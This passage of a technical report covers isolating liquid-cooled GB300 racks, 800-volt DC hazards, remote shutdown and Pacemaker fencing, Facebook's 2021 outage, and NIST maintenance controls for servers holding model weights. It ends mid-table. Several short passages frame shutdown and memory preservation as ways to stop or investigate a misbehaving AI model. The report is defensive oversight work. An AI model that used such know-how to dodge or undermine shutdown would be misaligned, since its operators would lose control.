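Touching a 50-volt busbar with dry hands is unlikely to cause a dangerous shock. Dropping a spanner across its two conductors is much more dangerous, because the power shelves could push thousands of amps through it, enough to melt metal and burn anyone nearby. NVIDIA's busbar is just above the 50-volt limit for the low-voltage exemption in the US electrical rule, and GIGABYTE's *DLB2-CB3 datasheet* gives 54 volts for its GB300 version. A 48-volt rack probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption either, because of the burn risk.

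### The manufacturer's power-down sequence

NVIDIA's guide describes a "cold reboot" that turns the whole rack off and on again. It is mainly meant to return the software to a known state, but NVIDIA also lists maintenance as a use, including replacing trays and cable cartridges. The table summarizes the sequence. Its first row is a separate command from the same guide. Staff should send it before the cold reboot so that the operating systems don't crash.

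| Step | Kind of step | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each compute tray's operating system to shut down | Software command | The tray still has power |
| Turn off AC power to all the shelves | Physical isolation if someone opens breakers or pulls out cables; otherwise a software command | Whether anyone can turn it back on |
| Wait three to five minutes for the capacitors to discharge | Release of stored energy | Whether they have discharged |
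| Ping every tray's management controller and operating system, and confirm that none replies | Test | Whether the trays are off or the network is down |
| Restore AC power to the shelves, wait two minutes and ping the controllers | Restoration, then a test | Whether the GPUs work |
| Wait for the switch trays to start, then set them up | Software commands | Whether the GPUs work |
| Turn on the compute trays through their controllers, wait five minutes and ping them | Software command, then a test | Whether the GPUs can exchange data |
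| Check the links between GPUs | Test | Whether the rack performs well under load |

The sequence works well for restarting a rack but includes neither a lock nor a voltage test. A ping, a short network message requesting a reply, is a weak test here because all the management controllers connect through switches at the top of the rack. If those switches failed while the shelves were still on, every controller would stop replying even though the busbar was still live.

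NVIDIA provides for a lock indirectly, by making the customer responsible for installing a main disconnect that controls power to the entire rack and is labeled as doing so. If the disconnect is a mechanical switch that can take a padlock, it is the natural place for the technician's lock. A disconnect that opens only half the feeds will leave the busbar live, because the remaining shelves will still power it.

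Lenovo requires its GB300 rack to be isolated more thoroughly for major work. In *Remove the busbar*, it tells technicians to pull out the power whips, then remove all the trays, switches and power shelves before loosening the busbar. Pulling out a whip may take two people. Lenovo also warns that neither the power button on a device nor the switch on its power supply cuts off the current to the device.

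Combining these instructions with the lockout rule gives a reasonable sequence for isolating a whole rack:

1. Drain the rack in the scheduler and shut down every operating system (software commands).
2. Open the main disconnect, or every breaker that feeds the rack, and lock it open (physical isolation).
3. Pull out every power whip and cover or lock its plug (physical isolation).
4. Wait at least five minutes for the capacitors to discharge.
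5. Test the busbar for direct voltage with a meter that has just worked on a live source (test).
6. Let hot parts cool, then remove the trays and shelves.
7. Close the coolant valves, release the pressure and drain the pipes, if the job involves them (physical isolation, then a test with a gauge).

Before restoring power, staff should also check the power restore policy. NVIDIA lets customers choose whether a tray stays off when power returns, starts automatically, or goes back to its previous state. "Always off" is the safest setting during maintenance because each tray then stays off until someone turns it on.

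### How long the capacitors take to discharge

The GB300's power shelves contain capacitors that smooth rapid swings in the GPUs' power demand. They store 65 joules per GPU, or 4,680 joules across the rack. In a rack like GIGABYTE's, with six shelves of six power supplies each, each supply would hold about 130 joules. A defibrillator typically delivers between 120 and 360 joules, so that much energy could be dangerous to someone who opened a supply.

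The energy in a capacitor is

*E = ½CV²*

where *C* is its capacitance in farads and *V* its voltage. NVIDIA gives the energy but not the voltage. If the capacitors operated at 400 volts (an illustrative figure), each supply would need:

*C = 2E/V² = 2 × 130 / 400² ≈ 0.0016 farads*

When the power goes off, a resistor inside the supply can drain the capacitor. The voltage after *t* seconds is

*V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/RC)*

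where *V₀* is the starting voltage and *R* the resistance. With an assumed resistor of 50,000 ohms, *RC* is about 81 seconds, which gives these results:

| Time since power-off | Voltage | Energy left in one supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 400 V | 130 J |
| 1 minute | 191 V | 30 J |
| 3 minutes | 44 V | 1.5 J |
| 5 minutes | 10 V | 0.1 J |

These assumptions fit NVIDIA's instruction to wait three to five minutes, although the real circuit may be quite different. Waiting doesn't confirm that the capacitor has discharged, because if the resistor has failed, the capacitor could stay close to 400 volts long after five minutes.

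The technician has little reason to touch the capacitors inside a power supply, since NVIDIA tells customers never to open the unit and to return it to the manufacturer instead. She might touch the busbar, so she should test it.

### Replacing one part while the rack runs

Isolating a whole rack to replace one part takes 72 GPUs out of service, so manufacturers design some parts to be replaced while the rack is running. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* lets customers replace power supplies, the management modules in the power shelves, and the drives that cache data. Replacing other parts goes through NVIDIA's support staff. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* similarly reserves most larger parts for trained technicians.

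| Part | State of the rack | Who replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Running | Customer |
| Cache drive | Running, if the operating system supports it | Customer |
| Compute tray or switch tray | The tray is off | Trained technician |
| Power shelf | Power whip pulled out | Trained technician |
| Busbar or coolant manifold | Disconnected from power and emptied | Trained technician |

A technician can safely replace a power supply while the rack is powered because the supply is an enclosed module and the others can carry its load. NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement* allows this only while at least four power shelves are fully healthy. An amber light identifies the failed supply. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* likewise advises checking the redundancy rules before replacing a supply or a fan. Skipping this check on a rack with several failed shelves could shut down all 72 GPUs.

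A compute tray takes much more work. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, the technician powers off the tray, slides it out and puts it on a lift tool. Once the tray is clear of the busbar, it has no power and no command can restart it. The technician can see the gap, which is better evidence of isolation than any reading on a screen. The busbar behind the empty slot may still be live, so she should keep tools and fingers out of the slot and fit a blank panel if it will stay empty.

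Lenovo's steps for removing a tray do not include pulling out the power whips, which suggests that the other trays can stay on. But Lenovo also tells the technician to disconnect the power cords, which a busbar-fed tray doesn't have, and refers to the instructions for powering off the whole rack. A site should confirm with the manufacturer whether the other trays can stay on before writing its own procedure.

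Leaving the rack on may also save less time than expected. NVIDIA lists tray replacement as one of the reasons for a cold reboot, so the whole rack may have to be turned off for a few minutes anyway. If so, it is simplest to turn it off before removing the tray and leave it off until the replacement is installed.

### Isolating the coolant

A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid around the racks and passes their heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. The two liquids stay in separate loops, according to the *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper* from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data centre equipment. Turning off the building's water therefore stops the cooling but doesn't release the pressure in the racks.

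Inside the rack, vertical pipes called manifolds carry coolant to and from the trays. Each tray connects to them through quick disconnects, couplings with internal valves that close as the tray slides out. This lets a technician remove one tray without draining the rack.

The removed tray still contains coolant under pressure. Lenovo has the technician open a drain valve gradually to release the pressure, then blow the liquid out with compressed air at 25 pounds per square inch (psi) for about five minutes. She fills the tray with nitrogen, also at 25 psi, checks the pressure on a gauge, and attaches a tag with her name, the time, the pressure and the type of coolant. The tag matters because the tray looks empty, but the maintenance has added stored energy in the form of pressurized nitrogen. New parts can also arrive pressurized. Vertiv (2024) ships a rack manifold with nitrogen inside at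 14 psi, which the installer must vent.

Replacing a manifold requires isolating the whole rack. In Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack*, technicians disconnect the power and remove all the trays, then close the ball valves on the hoses and drain the pipes. Lenovo's *Removing the manifold*, written for an older product, also requires removing power from the rack before connecting or disconnecting the water lines. The valves on the GB300 hoses have a button that the technician must press before turning them. The button prevents an accidental knock from opening a valve. It won't stop a colleague who opens one thinking the job is finished, but a lockable cover would.

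The order protects people as well as equipment. Lenovo warns of electric shock from the coolant and tells technicians not to work near live equipment with wet hands or when water has spilled. Someone who finds a puddle under a running rack should therefore cut the power at a distant panel instead of reaching for the power whips. Sending a remote "off" command first is also sensible.

Leak sensors can start this response automatically. NVIDIA's Mission Control software monitors leaks and can work with the building's control system. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Young, 2025) lists separate leak policies for a tray, a rack and a cluster. An operator could use these to turn off a single tray when it has a small leak, and to turn off the whole rack and close its valves when a hose bursts.

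An automatic shut-off has to stop the processors no later than it stops the coolant. Suppose a GB300 rack held 30 litres of coolant and the flow stopped while the processors kept working. The coolant would absorb 118 kW and warm by about 1°C per second on average, and faster next to the chips because the still liquid would not carry the heat away. The processors would slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage, but the sudden shutdown could interrupt the entire training run.

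After a planned stop, staff should leave the pumps running until the GPUs have finished ramping down their power and the processors have cooled.

### What changes with 800-volt direct current

NVIDIA wants future racks to draw far more power than a 50-volt busbar can comfortably carry. A rack using 1 MW would need 20,000 amps at 50 volts but only 1,250 amps at 800. NVIDIA planned full-scale production of 800-volt data centres for 2027, alongside its Kyber rack design, according to a company announcement republished by AIwire (2025). NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes how Kyber brings 800 volts almost to the GPU and steps it down to 12 volts beside the chip.

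Existing sites will encounter this voltage sooner. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* announces a power rack for the second half of 2026 that supplies 800 volts DC in buildings with AC distribution. The change will be gradual, though. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a power shelf for the GB300's successor that still takes AC at 346 to 480 volts.

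For a technician, the most obvious difference between 50 volts and 800 volts is the severity of a shock. If her body had a resistance of 1,000 ohms, a pessimistic figure that might apply to wet skin, 50 volts would drive 50 milliamps through her and 800 volts would drive 800 milliamps, which is easily enough to kill.

Stored energy increases with the square of the voltage, so the capacitor in the earlier example would hold 520 joules at 800 volts, four times as much as at 400. With the same resistor, it would still be at about 87 volts after three minutes, so a waiting time that was adequate for an older rack might be too short for a new one.

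Direct current is hard to interrupt because its arcs persist, as with the Daejeon batteries, and this affects the choice of isolating device. A semiconductor breaker can stop the current extremely quickly without drawing an arc, but it leaves no physical gap and can leak a little current. It therefore doesn't meet the US definition of an energy-isolating device, and the technician would still need a mechanical disconnect to put her lock on. She should open the disconnect only after the breaker has stopped the current, since separating the contacts under load could start an arc.

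According to Siemens, capacitors throughout a DC network discharge quickly into a fault and greatly increase the current. Engineers are still learning to model how converters and protective devices respond to this. IEEE's *Updates on DC Energy Risk Assessment for Data Centers* (2026), a panel session announcement, notes that DC sources pose different hazards from AC sources, and that the hazards also differ between DC sources.

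Engineers disagree about how severe the arc hazard will be. In IT Brief New Zealand, Tanuj Khandelwal, who runs the engineering software company ETAP, argues that traditional methods can be "overly conservative" because they don't reflect how complex DC systems operate. He may well be right about some designs, and Uptime Intelligence's *800V DC arc flash risks will depend on design* (2026) also says the risk depends on the system. But ETAP sells software for modelling this hazard, and Flex, which makes power equipment, describes detailed guidance for 800-volt data centres as "still maturing". Until tests show that a particular design is less hazardous, its operators should plan for the severe case and turn the power off before work.

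Replacing parts while the power is on is harder to justify at 800 volts than at 50. Schneider Electric has tested live replacement on 800-volt DC systems, and stopping the current before the contacts separate could make connectors safe. A site should see test results for its own connectors and loads before it allows live replacement.

NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are developing common designs through the Open Compute Project. They published a white paper in March 2026, followed in July by version 0.3 of a specification for transformers that use power electronics to supply the direct current. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production*, the specification requires several protections:

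- **High-resistance grounding** connects the system to earth through a large resistor, so that little current flows if one conductor touches the frame or a person.
- **Insulation monitoring** checks continuously for current leaking to earth.
- **Arc-fault detection** recognises the electrical signature of an arc so that the supply can shut off.

These measures reduce the harm from a mistake but do not isolate anything. High-resistance grounding, for instance, does not protect someone who touches both conductors. Training and standards also have to catch up. Converge Digest's *OCP Power Distribution Project Tackles Safety Gaps in High-Voltage AI Facilities* reports that another OCP project, with the safety company UL Solutions, is working on both for systems from 800 to 1,500 volts.

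NVIDIA's 800-volt design also adds energy storage at several points, with capacitors for very short power swings and batteries for longer ones. If any of those batteries feed the conductors that supply the rack, the isolation plan must list each battery unit as a separate 800-volt source with its own disconnect and lock, as it would for a UPS.

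## Switching servers off remotely and confirming that they are off

Technicians isolate a rack by hand, but the staff of a large cluster switch most servers off over the network, often from another building, and need a way to tell whether the command worked. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in high-availability clusters, where servers take over each other's work after a failure. If these engineers wrongly believe a server is off, they can destroy their data.

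### The commands and what "off" means

A remote power command goes to the server's management controller. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose specification Intel publishes, and the newer Redfish standard define most of these commands. Redfish comes from the industry standards body DMTF, which was still adding to it in 2026.

| Purpose | IPMI | Redfish |
|---|---|---|
| Let the operating system close down first | A soft shutdown that imitates a fatal overheating signal (optional) | GracefulShutdown |
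| Cut the main power at once | Power down | ForceOff |
| Imitate a press of the power button | None | PushPowerButton |
| Turn the server off and on again | Power cycle (optional) | PowerCycle |
| Imitate pulling out the power cords and putting them back | None | FullPowerCycle |
| Find out whether the server is on | Get Chassis Status | PowerState |

For a planned stop, staff should try the graceful shutdown command first, because it lets programs close their files. A server whose operating system has frozen may never finish a graceful shutdown, so staff should also set a time limit and force the power off if the server is still on when it expires.

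The controller's reply to a command is poor evidence that the command worked, because Intel's specification allows a controller to reply before it acts. Staff therefore have to check the power state separately. The status reply includes a warning flag for failed attempts by the controller to switch the server on or off. Redfish has a separate state, "PoweringOff", for a server that is still shutting down.

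A reading of "off" means that the controller has found the main power off. In IPMI, the reading is the same whether a server is on standby power or has no power at all. Under DMTF's definition of "Off", components may still have auxiliary power. *Platform Management*, part of a manual for an older Intel server board, lists what standby power feeds whenever the machine is plugged in, including the management controller, some network ports and two status lights.

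Most controllers run on the server's own power supply. If one of these reports that the server is "off", the server still has electricity, because the controller couldn't reply without it. Redfish also has no command that makes a server safe to open. DMTF lists 15 kinds of reset, and none of them removes standby power and leaves it off. The closest is FullPowerCycle, which restores the power immediately afterwards.

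A reading of "Off" doesn't prove that the server's work has ended either. Redfish's Suspend command saves the machine's state to disk and then powers it off. The power state then reads "Off", but the server can resume its work when someone turns it on.

### Why another server needs proof

Suppose two file servers share one set of disks. Only server B is using them, and server A is ready to take over if B fails. Then B stops responding. If B has crashed, A should take over at once, but B may only have lost its network connection and still be writing files. If A starts writing too, both servers may choose the same free disk block for different files, and one file overwrites part of the other. Engineers call this split brain.

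A training run can go wrong in a similar way if a scheduler loses contact with some servers and restarts their job elsewhere, because the old and new copies may both write checkpoints to the same folder.

The standard protection is fencing, which means cutting the suspect machine off from power or storage, and confirming this, before another machine takes over its work. Red Hat's *Fencing*, a guide to the open-source cluster software Pacemaker, gives its other name as STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". The guide includes an example with two database servers, each with a management controller and two power supplies. The two supplies plug into separate switched power strips, whose outlets staff or software can turn on and off over the network. If B stops answering, the sequence is roughly this:

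1. A waits for a random time of up to eight seconds, which makes it less likely that A and B switch each other off at the same moment.
2. A tells B's management controller to cut the power.
3. If that fails, A tells both power strips to switch off B's outlets. This counts as a success only if both strips report that they have done so.
4. If either strip fails, A goes back to the management controller and tries again.
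5. Once either method has succeeded, A takes over the database.

Larger clusters don't need the random delay. Pacemaker generally lets a group of servers fence others only if the group has a quorum, normally a majority, so two halves of a divided cluster can't both fence each other.

The program that sends IPMI commands for Pacemaker carries a warning that it might report success before the server is off. To prevent this, a setting makes the program send "off", check the power state for up to 20 seconds, and only then send "on". Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux that includes Pacemaker, doesn't support using a single power cycle command instead, because it may corrupt data.

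Some controllers also treat a request to cut the power as a press of the power button. The operating system then starts an orderly shutdown, which can hang. Nikolov (2021) warned on a mailing list that a server in this state could remain stuck indefinitely while still using the shared storage. Red Hat therefore tells administrators to set the operating system to ignore the button before they test fencing. A site should keep separate procedures for fencing and for planned shutdowns of training servers, because fencing needs an abrupt stop and a planned shutdown needs a gentle one.

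### When confirmation fails

If A can't confirm that B is off, A doesn't take over. According to Red Hat's documentation, no other cluster operation can run until fencing has finished or the missing server has rebooted and rejoined the cluster.

Each device has 60 seconds to respond by default, and Pacemaker extends this by a fifth to allow for its own processing. Trying the management controller and both power strips once could therefore take about three and a half minutes. After ten failures, the cluster no longer retries immediately.

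In the mailing-list post *DRBD 9 Primary-Secondary, Pacemaker, and STONITH*, Walton quoted a version of the Pacemaker guide which warned that a cluster would stop all its services if a server and its controller lost power together. He asked why, since a server without power is by definition down. He was right about the server, but the surviving machine cannot distinguish a power failure from an unplugged network switch, which would leave the server still writing to disk. In both cases, it receives no reply from the server or its controller.

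Stopping seems the right default. An outage costs money while it lasts, but the company may never recover corrupted files.

Staff can break the deadlock by going to the server, making sure it has no power, and typing a command that confirms this to the cluster, which then releases the server's work to other machines. The software can't check whether the server is really off. Red Hat warns that if it is still running, data will be corrupted and the cluster will fail. The command is no more reliable than the signatures on Piper Alpha, so whoever types it should have seen the unplugged cords.

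### Choosing an independent channel

Red Hat sets three rules for fencing devices. They must not depend on the same network as the cluster, at least one device for each server must have a separate power source, and none may rely on the suspect server working properly. The last rule excludes logging in and shutting the server down through its operating system.

| Channel | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
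|---|---|---|
| Management controller on the server's own supply | That the main power is off | Can't answer if the server loses all power |
| Switched power strips | That the server's outlets are off | Every feed must be off, and the list of outlets must be correct |
| Storage or network switch | That the server can't reach the disks or the network | The server keeps running |
| Watchdog timer inside the server | Nothing directly; the others wait and assume it worked | Depends on a part inside the faulty server |

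SUSE, another Linux company, calls built-in controllers inferior to power devices outside the server, because a controller fails along with its host. The built-in controllers are still worth trying first, since they are quick and already installed. Red Hat objects only to using one as the sole device.

A power strip's electronics sit upstream of its outlets, so the strip can still respond when a server's power supplies have failed or someone has unplugged it. But if the breaker feeding the strip trips, the strip and the server both stop responding. Red Hat's *Fencing Configuration* therefore recommends redundant power for the fencing devices, or several devices that don't share a supply.

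Servers with two power cords need two strips, and the cluster must switch both outlets off before it switches either back on. If it restarts the first outlet and then the second, the server always has power from one cord and never stops. Red Hat's *Configuring a Node with Redundant Power* warns that a server set up incorrectly in this respect "will not be fenced at all".

The strips also identify outlets only by number, so someone has to type in a list that matches those numbers to servers. If a technician moves a cord and doesn't update the list, both strips can correctly report that their outlets are off while the server that was meant to shut down keeps running and another one goes down. Testing can catch such mistakes. Red Hat recommends running the fencing command by hand, then through the cluster, and finally causing a real failure, for example by pulling out the network or power cables.

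Operators can also easily check whether the server's management controller still responds after both outlets are off. If it does, the server must have a power feed that nobody listed. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the server is off, because the network may have failed. The evidence is stronger if the controllers of neighbouring servers on the same network switch still respond.

Independently confirming that a server is off is harder in liquid-cooled AI racks. The trays in an NVIDIA GB200 rack share a busbar, so none has its own outlet. Staff may be able to switch off a single tray remotely only through its management controller. To check the power separately, they would have to turn off the whole rack or send someone to slide the tray out.

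The watchdog method relies on a timer instead of a reading. Healthy software keeps resetting the timer, called a watchdog. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the machine. The other servers wait for a set period, which Red Hat suggests should be twice the length of the timer, and then proceed as if the machine has restarted. This method doesn't need a working connection, but it provides no evidence that the particular machine did restart, so it would be a bad basis for letting someone open it.

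Cutting off a server's storage or network leaves it running, so an investigator can examine the faulty machine before anyone restarts it. Red Hat expects an administrator to do this. Administrators can also configure fencing to give a server time to save a copy of its memory before the power goes off. Either approach would preserve evidence about a misbehaving model, but blocking only the disks would leave the model able to use the network.

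### What fencing lacks compared with a lock

Fencing confirms that a server is off at one moment, so that another server can take over. The fenced server is usually meant to rejoin the cluster afterward. Red Hat's default fencing action is therefore "reboot", and administrators must specify "off" if they want the server to stay off. When a server is powered through two power strips, Pacemaker counts the reboot as a success as soon as both outlets are off. It then turns them on again, and logs any failure to do so but otherwise ignores it.

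This can endanger a technician. Suppose she turns off both outlets through the strips' web pages and opens the server without notifying the cluster software. When the server stops answering, the cluster fences it, as designed, because it has no record that the shutdown was deliberate. The "off" commands succeed because the outlets are already off, and the "on" commands then restore power while her hands are inside the server.

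Another administrator could also turn the server back on with one command, and so could a scheduler when a job requires it. A padlock would prevent all of this, but a fencing device is only a control circuit, and OSHA doesn't accept control circuits as isolation.

Several measures partly fill the gap:

- **Maintenance reservations.** In Slurm, an administrator can reserve servers for a maintenance period. Slurm won't start an ordinary job that would run into the reservation, which lets the servers empty gradually. Reservations normally have an end time, though, so if the repair overruns and nobody extends the reservation, jobs can return while the technician is still working.
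- **Taking the server out of the cluster.** Staff can disable its fencing device in Pacemaker. This must happen before anyone unplugs anything.
- **Blocking commands.** IPMI allows a controller to refuse chosen commands on chosen channels, such as the network, and the setting survives a power cut. It also provides for blocking individual functions of a command. A controller that supports this could refuse "power up" and still accept "power down".
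- **Fewer passwords.** A site can withdraw access to the management controllers and power strips from everyone except the person in charge of the job.

None of these blocks is equivalent to a lock whose key the technician holds. Under Intel's specification, the command for changing the blocks should always remain available on at least one channel. That is sensible, because a mistake could otherwise lock the owner out permanently, but it also means that somebody can always undo the block.

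IPMI also has a feature called "front panel lockout", which protects a running server by disabling the buttons that turn it off or reset it. The name could mislead someone trained in the OSHA rule, because the feature does nothing to protect people from the server.

The restrictions are still worth having. They are probably enough when the only risk is to data, such as when staff want a server to stay idle during a software update. When someone has to reach inside the server, the restrictions make it less likely to turn on unexpectedly, but that person should also unplug both power cords.

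### Meta's outage of October 2021

Remote shutdown depends on a working network. On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) lost the network that connects its data centres and could no longer control them remotely. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a summary of a talk by a Meta engineer.

Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess how much capacity was available on the backbone, the company's worldwide fibre network. The command took down every backbone connection. Facebook had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

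An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites hold the servers that translate web names into network addresses. When one of these sites can't reach the data centres, it treats its own connection as faulty and stops announcing itself to the internet. This is reasonable when only one site is affected, because traffic goes to a healthy one. That day all the sites stopped announcing themselves at once, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, even though the servers that translate names were still working.

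Anyone testing from outside would have found every Facebook service unresponsive and might have concluded that the machines were off. Power readings would have helped only a little more. Reported consumption at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts, about as much as a sizeable AI cluster draws, but it fell because traffic was lost, not because the machines were shut down.

The normal network into Facebook's data centres and the separate "out-of-band" network for emergencies were both down. Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed. Such a network is useful only if it shares nothing important with the normal one. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they relied on the same name servers.

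Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down. The buildings are hard to enter, and the company had chosen routers and other hardware that are difficult to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the fault and restore the backbone only after getting through the secure access procedures.

Facebook also had to bring services back gradually, because a sudden rise of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged electrical systems and a surge of traffic could have caused new crashes. It credits its "storm" drills with preparing staff for this. In these drills, staff deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

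Facebook judged that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That seems a fair trade for a social network, but a worse one for a company that might need to stop an AI system urgently. The servers in a cut-off data centre keep running, and the people trying to stop them remotely can neither send a command nor check whether the servers are on. Such a company should have staff near each site whom the guards will admit even when the network is down, and a printed list of the breakers they would need to open. It should also practise a shutdown with both remote paths disconnected.

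## Maintenance on machines that hold model weights: the NIST controls

A server can be unplugged, locked out and safe to touch while its drives still hold a working copy of an AI model. If a technician returns one of those drives to the manufacturer under warranty, the weights may go with it, and locking out the power and testing for voltage do not prevent this.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes a group on maintenance. Another NIST publication, SP 800-88, covers erasing data. Both are meant for federal agencies, but private companies can follow them voluntarily.

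### What a powered-off server still holds

GPUs and processors use memory that loses its contents when the power is cut, but drives keep any weights or checkpoints saved on them. If staff hibernate the server instead of shutting it down, for example with Redfish's Suspend command, the drive will also hold a copy of the server's memory.

Drives can also hold data that the operating system can't reach. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July 2025 draft of the current SP 800-88, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes (GB) of physical capacity, of which the user can address only 900 GB. Manufacturers include the extra capacity to improve the drive's speed and lifespan, and user data may end up anywhere in the full 1,024 GB.

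A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 GB and would fit on that one drive. A server used for training may hold only a fragment of a checkpoint, but a server that runs the finished model may well keep a complete copy on a local drive so it can restart quickly.

| Component | What it keeps without power | What to do before it leaves the site |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory and main memory | Normally nothing | Remove all power |
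| Drives | Weights, checkpoints, training data and logs | Erase or destroy them |
| Firmware chips | The built-in software of the management controller, network cards and GPUs, with its settings | Reset the settings and remove stored passwords |
| Key storage, on a drive or a security chip | The keys that decrypt the drives | Delete the keys with the device's own command |

Firmware is also a concern for equipment that stays. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, warn that tampered firmware can survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. New drives therefore don't make a suspect server trustworthy. They also warn that if nobody clears a GPU's memory after a job, the next user of a shared machine may be able to read the data left there. This can happen while the server stays on between jobs.

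Buyers can ask a manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the parts of a product that keep data without power. These statements are much easier to get before a large purchase, such as 10,000 servers, than after it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise caution in comparing them, because manufacturers describe the details differently.

### One repair under SP 800-53

Suppose the management controller fails in a server whose drives hold model weights, and the manufacturer sends a technician with a laptop and a replacement board. If she needs help, she may want a colleague at head office to connect remotely. The repair therefore brings an outsider, her equipment and perhaps a remote connection to a machine the company normally guards closely.

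FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* reproduces the 28 maintenance controls and enhancements in the May 2026 version of the SP 800-53 catalogue. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and it labels each control with the classes of service that must meet it. The three classes it lists range from Class B, which has the fewest requirements, to Class D, which has the most.

Control MA-2 requires organisations to schedule maintenance, approve all of it beforehand, monitor it, and keep and review records. NIST's discussion of the control, in *MA-2 Controlled Maintenance*, suggests recording the date and time, the work done, the names of the people who did it and of their escort, and any parts removed or replaced.

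A record like this resembles a permit to work, but it doesn't need to state how staff isolated the machine. None of the 28 controls requires staff to cut the power or fit a lock, so a site needs both the record and the permit. One form could serve as both, since the person who signs for the locked breakers is already at the rack and could also sign for where the drives went.

MA-3 covers the laptop. The organisation has to approve the technician's tools and monitor their use. At Classes C and D, it must also inspect them for unauthorised changes and check diagnostic media for malicious code. When she leaves, staff have to verify that the laptop holds none of the organisation's data, wipe or destroy the laptop, keep it on site, or get an exemption from a designated official. A manufacturer may object to leaving its laptop behind, so a company that does many repairs might prefer to buy its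 own diagnostic laptops and keep them on site.

### Who may touch the machine

Control MA-5 requires a list of authorised maintenance organisations or people. Anyone who isn't cleared for access needs a supervisor who is cleared and has the technical competence to follow the work.

Such a list might have helped at Daejeon, where the agency that ran the data centre thought everyone on site worked for the winning bidders. Checking names against it at the door would have prompted the agency to ask who the other workers were.

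An enhancement to MA-5 adds requirements for maintenance workers without clearance. Before these workers start, staff must clear all volatile memory, and remove or physically disconnect the drives and secure them. Electrical isolation normally clears the memory already, because it cuts all power. If staff can't clear or remove a component, the organisation needs an alternative safeguard.

FedRAMP requires the full version, which includes clearing the memory and removing the drives, only at Class D; an escort is enough at Class C. The full version seems worth the trouble for a server that holds the weights of a leading model, because removing a few drives takes minutes and an escort would have to watch the technician's hands the whole time. It would be the wrong choice straight after an incident, though, because clearing the memory could destroy the best record of what a misbehaving model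 was doing. Investigators should copy the memory first or find a technician with clearance.

Electricians and cooling engineers work within reach of the drives, even if they never log in to anything. A further enhancement requires unescorted people doing other maintenance near the system to have access authorisation. FedRAMP doesn't assign this enhancement to any class, but a sensible operator of a liquid-cooled cluster would adopt it anyway, because the cluster will have many such visitors.

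### Ending a remote session and checking that it ended

In the catalogue, "nonlocal maintenance" means maintenance done over a network. NIST's discussion in *MA-4 Nonlocal Maintenance* includes internal networks, so an administrator who sends commands to a management controller from a desk in the same building is also doing nonlocal maintenance.

Under MA-4, the organisation must approve and monitor each remote maintenance session, use strong authentication, keep records, and close the session and its network connections when the work is done. At Class D, the remote technician's computer must be about as secure as the machine being serviced. Otherwise, staff must remove the component to be serviced from the system and wipe it before the session, then inspect and wipe it again before reconnecting it.

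The NIST catalogue has separate requirements for closing a remote maintenance connection and for confirming that it has closed. FedRAMP requires the first for Classes B, C and D but does not require the second, MA-4(7), for any of them. A cloud provider can therefore meet FedRAMP's maintenance baseline at every class without checking that a remote session has ended. This is a weakness because a technician can close the window on her screen while the connection stays open.

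The check takes little work. Staff can look at the server's list of open sessions, check the firewall log for later traffic, and disable the visitor's account. They can then try to log in with that account to confirm that the attempt fails, just as workers press the start button after a lockout to confirm that the machine doesn't start.

### Checks before the server goes back

MA-2 requires staff to check every security control that the repair might have affected. These checks are separate from the load and training tests that show whether a server is fast enough to rejoin a run. A server could pass all of those tests while its new management controller still used the factory password.

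For a replaced controller, staff would want to confirm at least that:

- its firmware matches the version that the manufacturer published
- it is on the management network and no other
- nobody can log in with a default or visitor's password
- the drives are still encrypted
- the server is sending its logs to the usual place.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks software before it runs and is effective against firmware attacks. If a repair replaces the board that carries this component, staff should check that the new component works before relying on its results.

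SP 800-53 explicitly requires records of maintenance and remote sessions, and a list of authorised people. It leaves the organisation to decide most of the other evidence it keeps. The table gives a reasonable set of evidence for the repair described here.

| Control | What has to happen | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, before and during work | Approve, monitor and record the job | A signed approval, and a record with times, names and parts |
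| MA-2, removal from site | Approve the removal and erase the data first | A separate approval, and a certificate for each drive |
| MA-3 | Approve and inspect tools | A list of approved tools, the scan results, and a note of what left with the visitor |
| MA-4 | Control and end remote sessions | A log with start and end times, and a failed attempt to reconnect |
| MA-5 | Use authorised or supervised people | The current list, the escort's name, and the location of any drives that staff took out |
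| MA-2, after work | Check the affected security controls | Dated results from before the server returned to service |

### Erasing a drive or destroying its key

Before equipment leaves for repair or replacement, MA-2 requires the organisation to sanitise it, which means making the data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. NIST published the current revision of SP 800-88 in September 2025, replacing a 2014 edition. The July draft described these methods:

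| Method | What it does | What it protects against | Can the drive be used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location that the user can reach, or resets the device | Simple recovery through the normal interface | Yes |
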